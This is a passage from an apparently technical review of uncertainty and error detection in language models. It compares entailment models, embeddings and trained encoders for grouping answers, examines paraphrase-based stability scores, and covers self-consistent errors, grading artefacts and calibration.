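Four answers make six pairs. If the Titanic answers have the average similarities above, Model D has two identical pairs and four pairs at 0.36, so its uncertainty is 1 − (2 + 4 × 0.36)/6 = 0.43. Model E contradicts itself, but it has two identical pairs and four at 0.91, so its uncertainty is much lower than Model D's, at 0.06.

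An entailment model would probably make a different mistake and split Model D's answers into two groups, because its average entailment score on the pairs of full sentences and bare answers was 0.27. It should also split Model E's answers, which would be correct.

| Comparison and score | Model D, always 1912 | Model E, 1912 or 1921 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect comparison, semantic entropy | 0 | 0.69 |
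| Entailment model, semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| General embedding, 1 − average similarity | 0.43 | 0.06 |

Embeddings seem to be particularly weak at representing numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, and 50.0% of the time when the numbers were four-digit integers, which is no better than guessing. This task is harder than telling two years apart, because the model has to work out which number is larger. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It reports that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers followed their spelling more closely than their value, which may be a problem for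 answers such as "1912" and "1921" that contain the same four digits.

### Strict entailment and lenient embeddings

Entailment models tend to separate answers with the same meaning. In an example from Grewal and colleagues, one answer says that mitochondria "produce energy for the cells" and another that they provide energy "to cells in the body". The entailment model didn't classify the two as equivalent, although their cosine similarity was 0.974.

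Extra detail causes the same problem. Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions and found an entailment probability of 0.29, averaged over both directions. They explain that a short answer doesn't entail the additional detail in a long one. This can explain only part of the result, because the average would be at least 0.5 if the long answers reliably entailed the short ones. The entailment model must also often fail to recognize that a long answer entails a short one.

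Replacing entailment with embeddings can lead to accepting more right answers, but also more wrong ones. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, at each score's best cutoff, Grewal and colleagues' embedding score accepted 78% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 65% and 17% for semantic entropy. All three models they tested showed a net gain, but of only 3 to 7 percentage points. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) kept the grouping step but formed the groups by clustering embeddings. It reports "limited degradation" compared with entailment, so general embeddings aren't clearly the better choice.

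Hidden states can be similar for right and wrong answers that end in the same words. Hoche and colleagues compared such answers when the last four words matched, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film." and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film." In Llama 3.1 8B, the final-layer hidden states at the last token had an average similarity of 0.87. The last layer mainly predicts the next token, which is likely to be the same after either sentence. An earlier layer might distinguish the answers better, and so might sentences that end with the fact in question, as the Titanic answers do.

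Asking a language model to compare answers avoids some of these problems, because it can read both answers together with the question. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) asks a model whether two answers "give the same answer to the question" and uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no". To save time, it compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. It also reports how often a single group contains both an answer that matches the reference and one that doesn't, which is a useful check on any grouping. This check would catch a method that merged 1912 with 1921, but not one that separated "1912." from the full sentence.

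### The ideal similarity matrix

Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, compared an external sentence encoder with a model's own hidden states. (LVLMs are language models that also accept images.) They start from an ideal encoder, which gives two answers a similarity of 1 if they mean the same and 0 if they don't. For three answers, the similarity matrix would be:

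| | 1912 | In 1912 | 1921 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1912 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In 1912 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1921 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors in certain directions. Here they are 2, 1 and 0. In an ideal matrix, each nonzero eigenvalue is the number of answers that share one meaning, so the number of nonzero eigenvalues is the number of distinct meanings.

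Real encoders only approximate this ideal. For each of 100 questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote ten paraphrases of the right answer and five of a different answer, so an ideal encoder would give 10 and 5 as the two largest eigenvalues. The error in the last column is the largest difference between an actual similarity and its ideal value.

| Representation | Largest eigenvalue | Second largest | Error |
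| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 10.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| External encoder | 8.41 | 3.96 | 0.49 |
| Hidden state, layer 16 | 11.73 | 1.85 | 0.67 |

The error depends on the worst pair, so one odd paraphrase can raise it, whereas the eigenvalues depend on all pairs. If all pairs with the same meaning had one similarity and all pairs with different meanings had another, the external encoder's eigenvalues would correspond to similarities of about 0.80 for the same meaning and 0.14 for different meanings. For the hidden states, the similarities would be about 0.89 and 0.62. The hidden states keep paraphrases together slightly better but separate the two answers much less.

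Layer 16 came closest to the ideal, so this comparison, if anything, favours the hidden states. Some of their high similarity may come from a shared component of the kind that can lower a layer's SPS.

The external encoder separates different answers much better here than in the test with one altered fact, probably because different answers to a question about an image tend to use different words, such as "skiing" and "surfing". An encoder can therefore do well on this test and still fail to separate 1912 from 1921.

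Scores computed with the external encoder also predict errors better overall than scores computed from hidden states. In the 2026 study, Hoche and colleagues computed the same eigenvalue-based score from both representations. The score's mean AUROC was 0.68 with the external encoder and 0.64 with hidden states, although the hidden states did better on two of the six datasets. This comparison is less fair to the hidden states because they came from the last layer.

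### Training a model to compare answers

Hoche and colleagues divide a confidence score into a comparison step, which judges each pair of answers, and an aggregation step, which turns those judgements into one number. They argue that researchers have concentrated on aggregation while borrowing comparison models built for other purposes. Their alternative learns from the variation in a language model's own answers:

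1. Llama 3.1 8B writes ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from Natural Questions.
2. A larger language model marks each answer right or wrong against the reference.
3. The 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong answer go into the training set.
4. For each question, the procedure draws two right answers and one wrong one.
5. Training adjusts a sentence encoder, which reads the question together with each answer, so that the two right answers become more similar to each other than the first is to the wrong one.

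The loss for each set of three answers is

loss = max(0, s(right, wrong) − s(right, other right) + 0.2)

where s is cosine similarity. If the similarities are 0.91 and 0.80, the loss is 0.31, and training pushes the wrong answer away. If they are 0.45 and 0.80, the loss is zero.

The method assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This assumption suits factual questions better than questions with several valid answers. For example, "metformin" and "sulfonylureas" are both correct answers to the question about diabetes medication, but they don't mean the same thing.

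The eigenvalue-based score performed best when the encoder was trained with wrong answers to the same question as the right ones. These wrong answers usually share the right answers' topic and much of their wording, so the encoder has to learn to distinguish them by the fact that differs. The score's mean AUROC was 0.759 with these answers and 0.705 when the contrasting answers came from other questions. When training used only pairs of right answers, it fell to 0.650, below the 0.679 of the untrained encoder.

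After training, the average similarity between answers that differ in one altered fact fell from 0.91 to 0.45, while the average similarity between full sentences and bare answers rose from 0.36 to 0.57. With these figures, Model D's uncertainty in the Titanic example would be 0.28 and Model E's 0.37. The order is now correct, though the gap is small.

The encoder may learn to recognise right answers rather than equivalent ones, since training never treats two wrong answers as equivalent. Hoche and colleagues respond to this concern with an example in which two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France have a similarity of 0.98, about the same as two sentences naming Paris. This is thin evidence, because it is a single pair and the two sentences use almost the same words.

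### What better comparison is worth

The main test used six models, three of which also accept images, and six datasets, for 18 combinations in total. None of these models or datasets played a part in training. Each model answered every question 20 times. The table shows the mean AUROC of several existing scores before and after substituting the trained encoder:

| Score | Original | With trained encoder |
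| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Eigenvalue-based, external encoder | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Token entropy | 0.640 | 0.678 |

The best original score was 0.68, and the best new one was 0.76. The new encoder is about 30 times faster than the entailment model because it processes each answer once instead of processing every pair of answers.

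The trained encoder improved 120 of the 126 results across all seven scores and all 18 combinations. These results aren't independent, since the scores share the same answers. Three of the six failures came from versions of kernel language entropy on one dataset of image questions, and the other three came from token entropy on HotpotQA. Token entropy uses the encoder to weight the tokens of a single answer, much as SAR weights tokens by relevance, and doesn't compare answers.

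Semantic entropy improved by an average of 0.18 on the three text datasets but by only 0.05 on the three image datasets. Its original AUROC on the text datasets was unusually low, at 0.58 on TriviaQA and 0.49 on WebQuestions, whereas Wang and Zhang's values on TriviaQA, with other models, were all above 0.7. It was probably low because Hoche and colleagues set no limit on the length or form of answers, which produces the mixture of bare names and long sentences that entailment models handle worst. The gain would probably be smaller if the prompt asked for brief answers.

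Even with the trained encoder, the cutoff for calling two answers equivalent has a large effect. A version of semantic entropy that uses only the size of each group had a mean AUROC of 0.656 at a cutoff of 0.3, 0.724 at the chosen cutoff of 0.5, and 0.751 at 0.7. At 0.7, this simple score nearly matches the best one in the table. This supports the claim that how answers are compared matters more than how the results are aggregated, but a good encoder loses much of its advantage if the cutoff is badly chosen.

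By contrast, the choice of starting encoder hardly mattered. Six encoders gave mean AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.759 after the same training. Removing the question from the encoder's input lowered the mean slightly, from 0.759 to 0.742.

### Embedding models react to paraphrasing too

A neutral measure of meaning would give the same result if the texts were reworded. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) paraphrased the texts in standard benchmarks to test whether embedding models behave this way. In the similarity benchmarks, people have rated how alike the two sentences in each pair are, and an embedding model scores well if its cosine similarities rank the pairs in the same order as the human ratings.

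Across five embedding models and nine English similarity datasets, paraphrasing lowered the average score by 3.9 points out of 100. The largest drop was on STS12, where the best model on the original sentences, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, fell from 81.4 to 67.2. The average loss was 2.7 points over seven kinds of English task and 1.2 points in a test covering 25 languages. Scores fell on 18 of the 20 datasets. Larger models weren't more robust. The smallest Qwen3 embedding model lost 4.2 points on the similarity datasets, and the largest lost 5.0.

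Some of the drop may come from flawed paraphrases. People rated the paraphrases in eight other languages at an average of 4.05 out of 5 for similarity to the original, but only language models checked the English ones. Paraphrases that changed more words tended to cause larger drops, which could mean the embedding models depend on wording or that heavier paraphrasing changes the meaning more often. Frank and Afli favour the first explanation and suggest the models rely on shortcuts in the wording.

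An embedding therefore isn't a neutral measure of meaning for confidence scores. It comes from another model whose output shifts under meaning-preserving changes, so some of the instability that a score measures may come from the encoder rather than the answering model. Most of the ranking stays the same and the drops are modest on average, but they may be larger for the short answers used in most confidence experiments. Frank and Afli suggest that single words carry more weight in short texts, and one of the two datasets where results didn't get worse had very long texts.

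This problem especially affects methods that reword the question, because the question's wording influences the answer's wording. "Marie Curie was a native of which country?" encourages the answer "She was a native of Poland", while another wording might produce just "Poland". A comparison of embeddings would treat part of that difference as a change of answer. ESI avoids the problem by keeping the original answer fixed.

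### Comparison or input changes?

In the published results, changing how answers are compared has a larger effect than varying the wording of the prompt. With the prompts unchanged, the trained encoder raised the mean AUROC of semantic entropy by about 12 points on the 100-point scale and that of the eigenvalue-based score by 8. Cox and colleagues gained only about 3 to 6 points by spreading six answers over six wordings. Inv-Entropy's lead on MMLU also disappeared when Song and colleagues changed the model that compares the texts.

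These figures come from different models, prompts and baselines, so they don't show exactly how much of the gain comes from input changes and how much from better comparison. Better comparison probably helps most when answers vary in length or differ in a name or number. Input changes also help on their own, since ESI's gains don't depend on comparing finished answers.

Sampling also causes errors that better comparison can't remove. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that semantic entropy computed from ten answers is usually too low, because some of the meanings a model could produce never appear in the sample. An entailment model that puts equivalent answers in separate groups raises the entropy, so the two errors may partly cancel. Rewording the input could help by producing answers that repeated sampling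 misses.

The contributions of changing the input and comparing the answers can't simply be added, because changing the input helps only if the comparison method can detect the resulting differences. For example, if paraphrasing a question changes the model's answer from 1912 to 1921, but the encoder gives the two answers a similarity of 0.91, the stability score hardly changes. To separate the effects, researchers could collect equal numbers of answers from one wording and from several, then score both sets with a general encoder and with one trained on factual equivalence.

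## Stable wrong answers, and what the tests leave out

How much a stable answer is worth depends on how many wrong answers are also stable, and on how often the model is right to begin with. Take an invented example in which a model answers 100 questions and a score sorts the answers into stable and unstable:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 50 | 15 | 77% |
| Unstable | 10 | 25 | 29% |
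| All | 60 | 40 | 60% |

A user who keeps only the stable answers cuts the error rate from 40% to 23% but loses 10 right answers. The AUROC depends on two rates. A right answer is stable 83.3% of the time (50 of 60) and a wrong one 37.5% of the time (15 of 40). For a score with only two values,

AUROC = (1 + 0.833 − 0.375) / 2 = 0.73

Many of the published scores do about this well. Now keep both rates fixed and change only how many questions the model gets right:

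| Right answers out of 100 | Stable answers that are right | Unstable answers that are right | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 90% | 52% | 0.73 |
| 60 | 77% | 29% | 0.73 |
| 30 | 49% | 10% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 20% | 3% | 0.73 |

In every row, stability multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.833/0.375, or about 2.2, so odds that start low stay low. Accuracy does fall this low on hard question sets. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered 38% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and Llama 3 8B only 3.5%. With the rates in the example, a stable answer would be right 58% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 7% for Llama. The real rates presumably vary with the model and the questions, so these figures only show the size of the effect.

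### Errors that survive repeated sampling

Some of the best evidence on persistent errors comes from repeating a question in the same words, which is a weaker test than rewording it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. When a model's greedy answer is wrong, they sample 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They count the error as self-consistent only if an entailment model judges all 16 answers equivalent. Entailment models often separate answers that mean the same thing, so this rule probably misses some self-consistent errors.

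They counted these errors on SciQ and TriviaQA for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

This makes the remaining errors harder to detect, but it doesn't necessarily make consistent answers less trustworthy. Suppose a small and a large model each answer 100 questions, and each makes 10 self-consistent errors (these numbers are also invented):

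| | Right (consistent) | Wrong (consistent) | Consistent answers that are right | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 60 (50) | 40 (10) | 83% | 0.79 |
| Large model | 80 (75) | 20 (10) | 88% | 0.72 |

A consistent answer from the large model is more likely to be right. But half of its errors are consistent, compared with a quarter of the small model's, so its AUROC is lower.

Li and colleagues' results with two sizes of Llama 3 fit this pattern, though this is only one pair of models. On TriviaQA, the 8B model answered 65% of questions correctly and the 70B model 80%. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.84 with the smaller model to 0.73 with the larger. ESI's AUROC fell less, from 0.85 to 0.81, perhaps because rewording exposes some errors that repeated sampling misses.

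Tan and colleagues also tested how well existing scores detect each kind of error. They paired equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors with the same number of right answers. These are the AUROCs averaged over four models and both datasets:

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
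| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe plus a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost entirely by definition, because a right answer can at best tie with an error that the model repeats every time. The drops in the other rows are more informative, because those scores don't use repeated samples. Token probability does little better than guessing, so models seem to give many of these errors high probabilities too.

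The probe does better, even though it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. A model's hidden states can therefore contain signs of an error that its answers don't show. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics question on which a small Qwen model's sampled answers agree on a wrong result, while its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

### Checking with a second model

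The method in the last row of the table uses a second model that reads the question and the first model's answer. A probe on the second model's hidden states gives an error score, and the final score is a weighted average of this and the score from the first model's probe. This requires one pass through the second model, plus graded answers for training both probes.

Even a less capable second model helps a little. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama 3.2 3B raised it to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. The best weighting on validation data gave the second model 85% of the weight when it was Llama 3.1 70B, and all of the weight when it was Qwen2.5 72B. So when the second model is much larger, the method amounts to having a better model grade the answer.

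Tan and colleagues tried this because different models rarely share their self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. If a second model in the 100-answer example repeated a tenth of the 15 stable errors and agreed with 45 of the 50 stable right answers, about 97% of the answers both models agreed on would be right.

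That estimate is optimistic. The 9.6% comes from one pair of models, and the second is five times the size of the first, so it can probably answer many of the questions correctly. Tan and colleagues suggest that some self-consistent errors may come from widespread misconceptions in the training data. Models trained on similar text would tend to share those errors, so agreement between them would be misleading.

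### How well repeated sampling works on newer models

In *When Models Hesitate*, a paper from a student workshop at the language-processing conference ACL, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) use "answer instability" to mean variation across repeated samples of one prompt. They didn't test rewording. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answer the same 130 prompts five times at a temperature of 0.7, and measured instability as the entropy of the five final answers.

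The AUROC for predicting errors was 0.80 with Sonnet, 0.79 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 with Haiku and 0.64 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o made so few errors that its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 0.77. Arana and colleagues describe the score as competitive with semantic entropy, but that comparison isn't very informative because they group answers for semantic entropy by exact match after standardising the format, which makes the two scores nearly the same.

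The results also depend heavily on the task. The AUROC was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on mathematics, but 0.96 on instructions such as listing three colours in a set format. For those instructions, a program records only whether each output obeys the rule, and the score measures how much that result varies across outputs. A user who has such a program can check the output directly and doesn't need a confidence score.

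### Confident errors that depend on the wording

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models sometimes hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. The same hallucinations recur in different settings, which suggests that they aren't random. Existing mitigation methods have only a limited effect on them.

*HACK* (2025) separates these errors from ignorance. It first checks whether a model consistently gives the right answer when asked directly. If so, it looks for prompts with the same meaning that lead the model to a wrong answer. Such an error can have a high probability and recur across repeated samples, because measuring probability and resampling both use the same misleading prompt. Rewording the prompt can reveal the error, as in the Jay-Z example.

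Rewording doesn't expose an error if the model has learned something false and repeats it in every wording. Tan and colleagues didn't reword their questions, so their results don't show how many self-consistent errors would survive rewording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gives some indirect evidence. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, models chose at least two different answers to 15–30% of questions when the wording varied. Several models were much more consistent but often had low accuracy, so many of their wrong answers must have been stable.

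A model can also be stable because it declines to answer. In Faghih and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had conflicting results on 4% and 5% of questions, the lowest rates among the models with more than 1 billion parameters. Yet each got fewer than 1% of the questions right, and on a subset of them, they declined to answer more than 95% of the time. Counting "I don't know" as a stable answer would make these two look like the most dependable models in the test. Tan and colleagues avoid this by removing refusals before they calculate anything.

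### Right answers that look unstable

Instability is a poor sign of error when a question has more than one reading. Suppose someone asks "Who won Wimbledon in 2012?" Roger Federer won the men's singles and Serena Williams the women's. A model that can name both winners may answer Federer for one wording and Williams for another. This would lower the model's stability score, even though each answer is right on one reading.

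Answers can also differ only in how specific they are. "Poland" and "Warsaw" are both right answers to "Where was Marie Curie born?", but a method that treats them as conflicting would report uncertainty. Keeping the original answer fixed, as ESI does, doesn't fully solve this, because rewording the question can still shift probability from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that giving the error predictor information about which questions are ambiguous improved its predictions for every model, dataset and uncertainty score they tried. These scores all compare the meanings of answers, so the result may not hold for scores based on gradients or token-level shifts. The method also needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or not, which may not exist for a new subject.

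*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) avoids the labels by having a language model read several answers to a question and judge why they differ. To check these judgements, it clarifies the question and measures how far the uncertainty falls. On AmbigQA, the reductions were:

| Judged cause of uncertainty | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous question | 37% | 42% |
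| Both | 28% | 32% |
| Gap in the model's knowledge | 24% | 30% |

The order is what we would expect if the judgements were sound. But clarification also reduced uncertainty considerably when the judged cause was a knowledge gap, perhaps because a more specific question contains more clues. The average reduction therefore differs between the groups, but the reduction for a single question would be an unreliable guide to the cause of its uncertainty.

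Flawed paraphrases can also make a model's answers look unstable. Faghih and colleagues asked people to compare about 1,250 pairs of questions that had passed their automatic checks. People agreed that the two questions meant exactly the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset. If failures are independent, between 10% and 34% of sets of five paraphrases would contain at least one with a different meaning. However, a small change in meaning often leaves the right answer unchanged, and when they repeated the checks with several stricter judges, their conclusions stayed the same.

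They interpret a right answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. This is probably too generous, since a model that guesses between two countries has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five tries. They propose having the model paraphrase the question before answering, but this doesn't clearly recover hidden knowledge. On SimpleQA, it mainly made GPT-3.5 decline less often. The share of right answers rose from 9% to 12%, but the share of wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%, and accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

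### Whether strict grading causes the instability

Some measured instability may come from the grader. A program that looks for "Answer: B" will mark "The correct option is B" as wrong. If a new prompt makes the model phrase its answers differently, measured accuracy can fall even though the model chooses the same options.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier work. It compared rigid grading rules with a language model judge, checking whether a group of models ranked in the same order under different prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the average rank correlation between templates was 0.30 with the rigid rules and 0.92 with the judge. Average accuracy was also higher with the judge, because the rigid rules had rejected valid answers. Carefully designed rules gave results about as stable as the judge's.

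This is a good reason to distrust large swings in benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable, because gains and losses on different questions can cancel out. In Faghih and colleagues' test on TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B was right on 16.9% of questions both in their original wording and by majority over the wordings, but the two results differed on 23% of questions.

Occasional grading errors can't easily explain conflicts on that scale either. When Tan and colleagues checked their language-model grader by hand, it was wrong on 1 of 300 answers. If a model answered all six wordings of each question correctly and the grader made independent errors at that rate, about 2% of questions would get conflicting labels. Faghih and colleagues found conflicts in 40% of cases for GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA. To produce that many, the grader would have to be wrong on about 8% of answers.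 Harder questions may cause more grading errors, but probably not that many more.

But language-model judges can also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave judges two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both sets on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and choosing between two responses is less clear-cut than checking a fact against a reference. *JudgeSense* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should measure a judge's sensitivity instead of assuming it is negligible.

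How much grading errors matter depends on the confidence method. Faghih and colleagues measure stability from graded labels, so any grading error can look like a change of answer. ESI computes its score from token probabilities, and only the original answer is graded. A grading error can therefore make the score look better or worse in a test, but can't change the score itself.

### Graders, answer length and the choice of questions

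Even when the grader doesn't affect a confidence score, it decides which answers count as errors. Li and colleagues use the grading model BEM and accept an answer if its score is above 0.7. They compare this with a check for the exact reference text and with Rouge-L. These are the accuracies of Llama 3 8B under the three rules:

| Dataset | BEM | Exact text | Rouge-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 64.7% | 58.9% | 62.6% |
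| AmbigQA | 42.8% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 31.2% | 3.4% | 5.6% |

BEM is the most sensible rule for TruthfulQA, where the reference answers are long. When asked for the spiciest part of a chilli pepper, Li and colleagues' model answered "Placental tissue". The reference is a full sentence naming the placenta, and BEM accepted the model's answer while the other two rules rejected it. But ESI and SemGrad have their largest gains on TruthfulQA, where the results also depend most on the grader.

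Random grading errors pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5. If half of the answers are right and the grader mislabels a random 10%, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Errors that depend on an answer's length or style are worse, because they can favour one method over another. Li and colleagues changed the BEM cutoff and found that ESI still beat the other methods in most settings. This suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on the cutoff, but a test with a different grader would be stronger evidence.

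Li and colleagues also test mostly short answers, telling the model to reply in "one or few words". ESI averages over the tokens of an answer, so in a long text, one doubtful date among hundreds of other words could have little effect on the score. Li and colleagues suggest splitting long texts into separate claims and scoring each one. That is reasonable but would need testing, especially since Wen and colleagues' noise scores did badly on claims in biographies.

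Most of the tests also use factual questions, and stability varies with the subject. Faghih and colleagues found these rates for GPT-4.1:

| Dataset | Accuracy, original wording | Questions with conflicting results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 38% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 21% |
| GSM8K | 94% | 15% |
| MATH-500 | 94% | 8% |

A cutoff chosen on trivia questions may therefore be wrong for mathematics. Longer reasoning can also change stability. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters were more accurate and more stable when they reasoned at length, although considerable instability remained.

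The tests also cover a narrow range of models. Li and colleagues tested seven open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Self-consistent errors seem to make up a greater share of the mistakes in larger models, so an AUROC measured on an 8B model may not hold for a much more capable one.

### What the entropy weights contribute

ESI and SemGrad both weight tokens by entropy, which predicts errors to some extent by itself, so part of each score's success may come from entropy rather than stability.

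Suppose rewording shifted the output distribution by the same Hellinger distance for every token of every answer. Stability would then be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. But ESI multiplies this distance by the entropy, so its AUROC would equal that of average token entropy, which could be well above 0.5.

Li and colleagues tested different distance measures, numbers of tokens and kinds of rewording, but didn't test ESI without its weights. The closest comparison in their results is with length-normalised predictive entropy, a baseline that uses the probabilities of ten sampled answers. Averaged over four models, ESI with paraphrases beat it by 3.7 points on SciQ, 4.0 on TriviaQA, 4.6 on AmbigQA, 4.8 on TruthfulQA and 8.2 on CoQA (on a 100-point scale). ESI therefore seems to capture more than entropy. But ESI's weights come from the tokens of one greedy answer, not from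 sampled answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the weights' effect.

Removing the weights from *SemGrad* is a more direct test. It lowers performance by 3.4 points on TriviaQA but only 0.4 on TruthfulQA. If the weights helped ESI by the same amounts, they would account for more than its whole 1.9-point lead over SAR on TriviaQA, but little of its 3.7-point lead on TruthfulQA. This is speculative, because *SemGrad* and ESI use the weights in different calculations.

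Where the information comes from matters for interpreting the results, but not for a user who only wants to find errors. To show that stability predicts correctness, researchers should report scores for the entropy alone, the shift alone, and the two combined, all on the same answers. They could also compare stable and unstable answers that have about the same entropy.

### Independent comparisons and calibration

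A new method usually does best in its inventors' own tests, so independent comparisons are valuable. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) evaluate 21 methods with five models on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They use seven measures of ranking, calibration and the trade-off between answering more questions and making more errors.

For direct answers without written reasoning, the benchmark covers 16 methods, none of which changes the input. The paper's survey of existing work includes SPUQ, but this experiment leaves out SPUQ, ESI and SemGrad. The benchmark therefore doesn't rank perturbation-based scores in this setting, though it does show which methods they would have to beat. EigV and Deg, which both measure agreement among sampled answers, were the best overall. Deg is based on the average similarity of all pairs of answers.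 The probability of the whole answer came next, and it requires no extra samples.

The order changes a lot from model to model. These are some of the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EigV | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
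| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

P(True) was the best of these methods with Qwen3 4B and no better than guessing with the two Llama models. It would therefore be a strong baseline for a new score tested only on Qwen3 4B, but a very weak one for a score tested only on Llama. Work on stability often reports leads of one or two points on a few models, which look small next to these differences in P(True)'s performance between models.

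Wang and Zhang's comparison is still the best independent evidence on rewording. It includes SPUQ and Inv-Entropy but not ESI or SemGrad.

Ou and colleagues' results also show that scores with similar AUROCs can differ widely in calibration. With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, the probability of the whole answer and a score based on average token probability ranked answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.82. But their expected calibration errors were 0.22 and 0.60. Someone who read the second score as the probability that an answer was correct would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy.

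Li and colleagues report only AUROC for ESI, and the published SemGrad results are also AUROCs, so a user has to grade some answers to learn what a given ESI or SemGrad score means. As the 100-answer example shows, those answers need to come from questions of similar difficulty. On GSM8K, where Qwen3 4B had to answer without writing out its working, EigV's AUROC was 0.52. Averaged over all possible cutoffs, about 95% of the answers it would have kept were wrong.
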